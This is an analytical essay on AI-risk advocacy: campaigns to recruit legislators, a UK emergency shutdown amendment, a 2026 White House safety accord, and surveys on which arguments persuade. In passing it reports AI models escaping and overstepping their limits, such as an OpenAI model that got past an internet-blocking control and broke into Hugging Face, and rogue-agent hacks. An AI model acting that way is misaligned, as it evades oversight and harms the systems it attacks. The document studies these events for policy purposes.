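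| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters against net zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | 17 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus | More than 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 |
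| Results UK | Joined cross-party groups | More than 375 | 40 years | 9 |

ControlAI does well here, but its lead shrinks if we count only MPs. It had recruited about 46, or 35 a year. Zero Hour, which the two authors consider its closest equivalent, recruited 192 MPs in five and a half years, the same rate. The People's Pledge recruited MPs more than twice as fast. The authors put ControlAI's share of all parliamentarians at 8.9%. That implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the membership of the two Houses at Westminster, so they seem to have counted signatories from the devolved legislatures but left those legislatures' members out of the total. The 93 signatories at Westminster are about 6.6% of its members.

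Still, Zero Hour began after Parliament had set a net zero target and declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and a public that wanted a referendum. ControlAI matched Zero Hour's pace among MPs on a subject many of them had never heard of. It also recruited its signatories before the rogue-agent hacks of July 2026, so politicians did not need a dramatic incident to persuade them to sign the warning.

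This does not show that talking about extinction recruits MPs faster than talking about weapons would, because ControlAI did not try both. Politicians who accept a meeting about superintelligence are also probably more open to the subject than those who ignore ControlAI's email.

Winning signatures is also far from passing a law. The Big Ask helped produce the Climate Change Act, and the People's Pledge contributed to a referendum, which lgonza and the co-author acknowledge was a much bigger success than anything ControlAI had achieved. ControlAI mostly reached backbenchers, who don't control the government's programme. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers recorded at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The technology department alone met Google and its DeepMind laboratory 37 times, and held 28 meetings with everyone outside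 the industry combined.

### An emergency power

On 18 March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs tabled NC12, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, the MP who drafted it, supports ControlAI, which helped him draft it. Eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an "AI security or operational emergency", meaning one that is reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure, seriously weaken national security or do severe harm to human life on a large scale.

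An MP could support this power out of concern about hackers alone. The amendment addresses loss of control through a second duty, which would require the minister to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI. It describes superintelligent systems as able to "escape human oversight". ControlAI had recruited its supporters by talking about extinction, but when it helped write legislation, it described the power in terms a security minister would use.

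NC12 would address the fear of runaway AI fairly well if officials discovered the problem in time and the system was running in Britain. It would be much less useful against copies in other countries, and it would not stop a company from training a dangerous model.

By 5 May, NC12 had received press coverage, but the House of Commons had not considered it. Backbench amendments such as this one rarely become law without government support.

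### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy lobbied openly in Washington. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, said its mission was to "directly and openly" urge Congress to pass strong safety laws. It worried most about biological weapons, AI systems rapidly improving themselves, and people gradually losing power to machines. It did not ask for a pause, but it wanted the government to be able to impose one. It also held events on AI and music, education or national security, because those subjects attracted staff who would not have come to hear about catastrophe.

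The centre held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, with never more than ten full-time employees. Green-Lowe was startled by how many staff had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe. Three offices accepted changes the centre suggested to their bills, such as giving a safety office more power. None of those bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican whom the centre had endorsed, later sent AI companies a letter that echoed some of the language in its candidate questionnaire.

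Green-Lowe knew that a polite meeting proves little, because congressional offices find it easier to humour a group than to offend it. He therefore pointed out that senior staff and committee lawyers kept meeting the centre and asked for its advice. If so, the centre had not lost access by talking about catastrophe. But he was writing a fundraising appeal and could not name the offices that had accepted the centre's edits.

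The centre ran out of funds in 2025. Green-Lowe wrote that its traditional donors would not keep funding it and that it would have to close unless it found new money within 30 days. The centre had already rewritten its model law to suit Republicans, so that the law relied more on private auditors and less on a new bureaucracy. Its collapse is better evidence about donors than about lawmakers, although some donors may have decided that its lobbying was not working.

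ControlAI has since started working in the United States. With little more than one full-time employee there, it briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices in about nine months.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic after four months as a researcher. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before 2030. He lost his equity in the company by leaving. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported on what happened in Washington that week.

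Several of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with his claim while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger repeated that they did believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance of extinction above 10%. Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could happen within a few years.

Dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans, including Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, who wanted a special session on AI. They disagreed about what to do:

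- Lieu promoted a bill he had already introduced with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to make developers build a "kill switch" into AI systems.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- Moran himself wanted careful policymaking that would let AI flourish.
- Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee, an idea that Lieu had also raised privately with Democratic leaders.

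Ted Cruz led the Senate effort to stop states from regulating AI. A year later, according to The Korea Daily, he too was drafting a bill on catastrophic risks with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Advocates had treated him as a fixed opponent, so the change is striking. But federal rules could replace state ones, so he may still want to stop states from regulating AI.

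House leaders did very little. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote the following week on a narrow bill about data centres and gave no sign of a broader effort. The House had only four working days left before the November elections. Many Democrats were already saying they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won a majority. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether he wanted a select committee, and some members feared it would take work from their own committees.

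The most senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong about extinction and that anyone who brought in "extreme predictions like that usually undermines their credibility". Advocates of accepted frames predict this reaction, and it came from someone who might soon chair a committee. Yet the same lawmaker supported a select committee that would study extinction risk, because it would save other members' staff from having to learn about AI.

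The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, was more dismissive, saying that competition, cooperation within industry and open communication with the government could deal with the risks. He had reasons to distrust a warning from Anthropic's staff however they worded it, because his department was already in a legal dispute with the company, had labelled it a supply chain risk and was moving its classified work to other companies.

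The effects of these warnings and of the summer's hacks are hard to separate. In the same week as Coxon's post, Senator Josh Hawley demanded details from OpenAI about one of those hacks. The partisan split among the lawmakers who spoke up suggests that any law that follows is less likely to last.

### The "Super Intelligence" order and the accord

The White House responded on 29 September with *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which announced an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use. Trump also asked Congress to write the new name into law.

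On the same day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) pointed out in *AISN #83* that the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. This matters to campaigners because a ban on "super intelligence" sounds like a ban on chatbots in the government's new vocabulary, and they have spent years explaining that they want to ban superintelligence and keep ordinary AI.

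The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. The fullest description is in Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that models do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways".
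2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from everyone involved and oversee the fixes.

The accord's first layer covers much of what "loss of control" means, though Mascellino's account does not include the phrase. A model that broke out of a test and attacked another company without instructions would be hacking in an unintended way. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents of roughly this kind, and Mascellino connects the clause to them. The accord therefore covers more than misuse, which the government's June order on testing barely did. As he describes it, the accord does not mention extinction or set a level of danger at which a company must stop.

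The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The signatories agreed only that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

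Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, noted that the top laboratories already had controls of the kind they promised in the accord, and that these sometimes failed. The OpenAI model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face had got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. An auditor might have found that weakness, but the accord gave nobody outside the company the power to make OpenAI fix it.

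Reactions to the accord depended on what people had wanted from it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made voluntary pledges at the White House within weeks of both the 2023 and the 2026 extinction warnings. When the government announced the 2023 pledges, it was already drafting an executive order with binding duties, but in 2026 it presented self-regulation as its main policy. The 2026 pledges were better targeted at loss of control, perhaps because models had escaped by then.

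### Distraction and self-interest

Some critics of the AI industry were as suspicious of the September warnings as the Pentagon was. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid the harms people already know about from data centres, military AI and chatbots in classrooms. Opposition to all three was growing when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX suddenly joined the calls for a slowdown. Her argument does not depend on whether they meant it, because a sincere warning can distract from those harms as effectively as a cynical one.

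House leaders, at least, still attended to present concerns that week, choosing data centres as the AI issue for a vote. Experiments on the public have found little sign that warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. But legislators have less time than the public, and a committee that spends its year on runaway AI may hold fewer hearings on surveillance. Advocates can reduce that conflict by asking for measures that serve both purposes, such as independent audits that examine whether a model deceives its overseers and whether it encourages teenagers to harm themselves.

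Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, made a more specific complaint about money. They suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a slowdown because the companies were spending so much. Amodei had proposed letting the biggest companies coordinate their pace, which competition law might otherwise forbid, and Wimbish and Dayen thought this looked like a cartel. They interpreted his statement that the government and the public should have a stake in AI as a request for taxpayers' money. They also thought panic was the worst setting for making good policy and that lawmakers should start with existing laws.

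The warnings did have costs for the people who gave them. Coxon gave up his shares, and Hubinger and Marks spoke while their employer was preparing to sell shares to the public. Lennard herself noted that AI stocks had fallen. In a leaked prospectus described by Basu, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. We can infer little about sincerity from the prospectus, because companies list risks in these documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

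The critics' point about remedies is harder to answer. The companies might gain from permission to coordinate, and they lost little by signing an accord that let them choose their own auditors. They would gain much less from a regulator that could block a release. A lawmaker can see the difference without deciding whether Amodei is sincere. Existing laws would not be enough for someone worried about loss of control, either. They may let a court punish a company after its model has broken into someone's servers, but Congress has passed no law requiring anyone outside the company to test the model first.

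### From the warnings to December

By early December Congress had passed neither the Sanders ban on superintelligence nor any of the three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. California had already enacted rules for independent auditors of AI products in the week of Coxon's post, and OpenAI's head of global affairs supported them. The legislature must have been working on that law well before Coxon resigned.

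Campaigners were also trying to keep the subject in public view. In October, Hiscott and Hendrycks described the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) reported on 6 December that the companies would hire outside auditors under the accord by the end of the month, and that they had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. These deadlines make it easier to see whether the companies keep their word, but the companies will still be paying their own auditors.

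The select committee remained a proposal for the next Congress, which meets in January 2027. In September, most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support and a decent chance. It would let members hear evidence on loss of control without every committee having to become expert in the subject, but any bill it recommended would still need votes from colleagues who think Coxon was wrong.

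## What do surveys and experiments show about which reasons persuade?

Some critics say that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, said that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance.

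They recruited 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about existential threats from AI. Others read five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so the sets differed in content but not much in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

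The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential disaster, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on views of present harms was inconsistent:

| Rating of present harms | Effect in an earlier study | Effect in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
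| How much they would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the +0.18 was statistically significant. The −0.42, the only result that supports the critics, narrowly missed significance, and the larger third study did not replicate it. Whichever headlines people had read, they thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

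That is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers care less about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about how legislatures divide their time.

### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages would make people act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the strongest and the weakest. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message a little more than three times on average.

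Of the six themes, jobs ranked first and children second, with the three messages about children doing about equally well. Weapons did modestly well overall and best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as weakest, and existential risk had the lowest score. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

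Forcing people to choose between messages is useful because many respondents will call every message compelling if they can. But the scores only compare messages with each other. The study had no group that read no message, so it can't show that even the winning message persuaded anyone. Each theme also had only three messages, so one weak message could pull down its average. This happened to the mental health theme, which included a message about a chatbot therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore".

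Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the result: reminders of death make people defensive, most people underestimate exponential growth, and nobody has personally experienced an AI takeover. They took these ideas from research on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the reasons apply to AI.

Their focus groups also complicate the advice to lead with jobs. Participants cared deeply about work but rarely saw the threat to jobs as a political issue, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore do best in testing and still lead people to take a course rather than call a senator.

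Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. All of them want governments to reduce existential risk, so they had no obvious reason to want the existential-risk theme to lose. But Seismic's earlier research had already pointed them towards everyday concerns.

### Why an off switch polls so well

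Eight months later, Americans seemed very worried about losing control of AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll the institute ran on 10 and 11 June 2026 of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Of those polled, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84% agreed that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. Similarly, 82% said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

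This can be true even if the extinction message comes last in a message test. Suppose 100 voters all want an off switch, and all of them find a message about jobs more compelling than one about extinction. Support for the off switch is 100%, but the extinction message still ranks below the jobs message.

People in the two studies also judged different things. To accept an extinction message, they had to believe an alarming forecast, but they could support an off switch as a precaution without expecting a disaster. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives some direct support for this explanation. In the first round of the firm's focus groups, where participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened, they supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

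The question format probably raised the figures too. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing that there should be an off switch, and some people tend to agree with any statement that sounds reasonable. The 84% item also combined two claims, so a voter who only wanted Congress to look into the matter might have agreed with the whole sentence.

When the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight, support varied a good deal with the wording:

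| Proposal | Type of question | In favour | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards instead of no regulation | Choice | 78% | 8% |
| A focus on safety review instead of AI's opportunities | Choice | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, instead of a light touch | Choice | 68% | 20% |
| Required instead of voluntary review | Choice | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led instead of company-led standards | Choice | 62% | 24% |
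| Mandatory safety testing before release | Support or oppose | 71% | 13% |
| A formal review process before release | Support or oppose | 65% | 19% |
| Federal national-security testing | Support or oppose | 59% | 23% |

National-security testing came last, but its gap from the 78% at the top is misleading evidence against leading with security. Mandatory standards got that 78% against an unpopular alternative, no regulation at all. The alternative can matter a lot. In the same poll, an identically worded ban on local data centres got 57% when the other choice was data centres with no AI rules, and 38% when it was data centres with guardrails.

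A fairer comparison is between security testing, which 59% supported, and mandatory safety testing before release, which 71% supported, because both were simple support-or-oppose questions. Most of the gap came from Democrats, whose support was 16 points lower for security testing, compared with seven points lower among Republicans. So security may be a poor lead argument for a mixed audience and a tolerable one for conservatives. But the security question also specified federal testing, and some voters may have objected to the federal government running the tests rather than to the security reason.

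Pollsters also choose which results to publicise. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people online in March 2026 and found that 69% expected superintelligent AI to be harmful and 17% beneficial. In the same survey, 44% were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accuses the firm of leading with the first result and playing down the second. The two results don't conflict, because a person can like the AI that exists and fear a superintelligence. ITIF's stronger complaint is about an advertisement Blue Rose tested on voters, which said AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF says no credible research supports that figure. If that is right, campaigners who use accurate numbers shouldn't expect to match the advertisement's effect.

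Competition with China is an accepted reason that opponents of regulation also use. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters. When the firm asked them directly to weigh rules against the risk of the United States losing its lead, they consistently preferred rules. This suggests that advocates of regulation can answer the China argument in front of voters without adopting it.

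### Officials and security specialists

Advocates mostly need to persuade officials, but few surveys cover them. One that does, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), compares 524 officials surveyed in 2022 with 504 surveyed in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, far more than sampling error would explain. ChatGPT became famous between the two surveys. The surveys didn't test different arguments, so the rise is better evidence for the effect of events than for the effect of wording. Local officials also don't vote on federal bills, and these answers are now at least three years old.

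A more recent survey reached people closer to federal policy. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American specialists for the Institute for Security and Technology between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Some 87% had worked in government, with a median of ten years' service. Asked to rank the threats that AI poses to national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three, and 51% included automated disinformation. Security flaws in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems tied for third, at 39% each.

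These specialists also took loss of control seriously. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. They considered the worst outcomes much less likely. About a quarter saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many of them must therefore expect losses of control that fall well short of catastrophe.

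An advocate facing this audience could talk about misuse and loss of control together without sounding eccentric. An advocate who led with extinction would be asking most of them to accept a danger they consider very unlikely. But the survey only measured their existing beliefs, not how they would react to either approach.

In the foreword, Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. But only 56 people gave concrete answers to both relevant questions. Of those, 25 put the risk in a higher range than their own limit, and nine put it in the same range. These 34 people are less than a third of the whole sample, and some of the nine may have meant a figure slightly below their limit.

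The sample probably leans towards people interested in AI risk. The researchers found participants through professional networks and referrals from other participants, and 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, supported the project.

The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face. Most of the other evidence is older still:

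| Study | When people answered | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* | 2022 and 2023 | Opinions on regulation |
| Hoes and Gilardi | February to June 2024 | Beliefs about risks |
| Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* | October and November 2024 | Policy opinions and petition signing |
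| Trippenbach and colleagues | October 2025 | Choices between messages |
| Change Research | February 2026 | Policy preferences |
| Blue Rose Research | March 2026 | Opinions about AI |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Policy preferences |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | April to July 2026 | Forecasts and priorities |
| Engagious | July and August 2026 | Reactions to scripts |

Only Engagious spoke to people after the disclosure, so the low scores for existential risk date from before a rogue agent was in the news and may be out of date. Every study here predates the public warnings of September 2026.

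### From opinions to action

Battiston and colleagues came closest to measuring political action. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, funded by Italy's Province of Bolzano. Some participants read one of three versions of an invented politician's statement about automation and AI, while a control group read nothing. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician promised growth and new jobs. The balanced version included both hopes and fears.

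In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, but it did not make people more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered willingness to sign by about three points.

Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, but about 3% of the sample did. The survey's layout may explain part of the drop, because the polling company allowed the petition link only on the last screen. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, after an American election and the fall of the German government, the statements no longer made any difference to their policy views.

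A warning about jobs, the theme that did best in the later message test, changed opinions slightly and briefly and did not increase willingness to act. The two studies used different texts and the petitions varied in their demands, so this result doesn't refute Trippenbach and colleagues. But their respondents only chose between messages on a screen, and what people say they will do can be a poor guide to what they do.

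None of these studies recorded votes or calls to lawmakers. A large majority of voters can support a policy and still not punish a politician who ignores it. Seismic surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, and they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that doesn't show that they would base their own votes on it.

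The gap between public opinion and enacted policy is even wider. In the June 2026 poll, 65% of voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review, but President Trump had made review voluntary eight days before the poll began. Only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, yet Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their draft freeze on state laws that same month. Advocates can use a poll to show a lawmaker that voting for their bill would be politically safe, but they still have to give the lawmaker a reason to vote for it.

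### Would two reasons do better than one?

People who favor giving two reasons expect the second to add support, because listeners care about different things. Suppose that of 100 legislators, 40 would back a testing law only because of weapons, 10 only because of loss of control, and 15 for either reason. The other 35 would never back it. Mentioning only weapons would win 55 votes, while mentioning both reasons could win 65.

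The rival prediction is that a weak reason dilutes a strong one, because listeners may judge a case by the average quality of its arguments instead of adding them up. If a legislator rates the weapons argument 8 out of 10 and the loss-of-control argument 4, the pair averages 6, and the advocate would have done better to make only the weapons argument. If the legislator rates the loss-of-control argument 9, the pair averages 8.5, and making both arguments is better.

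In the example of 100 legislators, mentioning both reasons does worse only if it drives away more than 10, or a quarter, of the 40 who care only about weapons. Advocates who want to leave out loss of control are betting that mentioning it would drive away at least that many. That bet probably became riskier after July 2026, when rogue agents made the loss-of-control argument easier to believe.

No experiment on AI seems to have directly tested the effect of giving two reasons for the same law. Hoes and Gilardi gave each group only one kind of headline, and Trippenbach and colleagues never combined themes in a message. The most popular option in the AI Policy Institute's poll mentioned both dangers, promising guardrails against AI that helps make bioweapons or evades human control. It was chosen by 78% of voters, so naming loss of control did not prevent broad support, but the poll had no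 version that mentioned bioweapons alone. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, less than their pessimistic one did, but its extra material argued the other way instead of adding a second reason for intervention.

Engagious tested scripts closer to what a dual-rationale advocate would say, using separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The scripts began with present concerns such as jobs, children and privacy, then moved to catastrophic risk and ended with proposals for regulation. The firm hoped that discussing familiar problems first would build enough trust to raise the less familiar one.

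In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script supported the catastrophic part with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. The firm says the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation.

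This suggests that the order of reasons matters less than having a real example to connect them. But Engagious published no participant numbers and did not assign people to scripts at random. Between rounds, it also dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanising, and openly acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. It had no group that heard only about present harms, so nobody can say what the catastrophic part added.

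Its problem with the three executives also shows that people judge speakers as well as arguments. To separate the two, the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* removed the names from public figures' statements about AI and showed the statements to voters in random order.

Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports on experiments in which AI programs tried to moderate people's political views. Messages customised for each person did no better than one basic argument. If that also holds for human lobbyists talking about AI, advocates may gain less than they expect from choosing a separate reason for every audience. But lobbying a congressional office is very different from talking to a chatbot.

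A proper test would describe the same law to everyone, such as one that requires government testing before release, and randomly divide people into five groups:

1. The first reads only the description of the law.
2. The second also reads that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons.
3. The third reads that developers could lose control of an AI system.
4. The fourth reads both reasons, with half the group seeing each one first.
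5. The fifth reads about biological weapons and cyberattacks, in a text as long as the fourth group's.

If the fourth group supported the law more than the second group did, the second reason would have helped. The fifth group controls for length, since any longer message might do better whatever it says. Researchers should also ask people what the government ought to test for, because a message could win support for the law while leading people to want only weapons tests. They should then offer participants a real action, such as writing to a representative, and question everyone again a month later.

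Measuring action would make the study much bigger. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, each needs about this many people:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups who support the law, or who act. To detect a rise in support from 60% to 65%, researchers would need about 1,500 people per group, or 7,500 in all. To detect a rise in action from 3% to 4%, they would need about 5,300 per group, or 26,500 in all.

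A campaign group that sincerely holds both reasons could run a version of this on lawmakers. It could write to every congressional office to ask for a meeting, mention only misuse in half the letters and both dangers in the rest, and count how many offices in each half agree. Congress has 535 voting members. If about 30% of offices normally agreed to meet, the group would have a good chance of detecting a difference between the halves only if it were roughly 11 percentage points or more. The same test on state legislatures, which have more than 7,000 members, could detect a much smaller difference.
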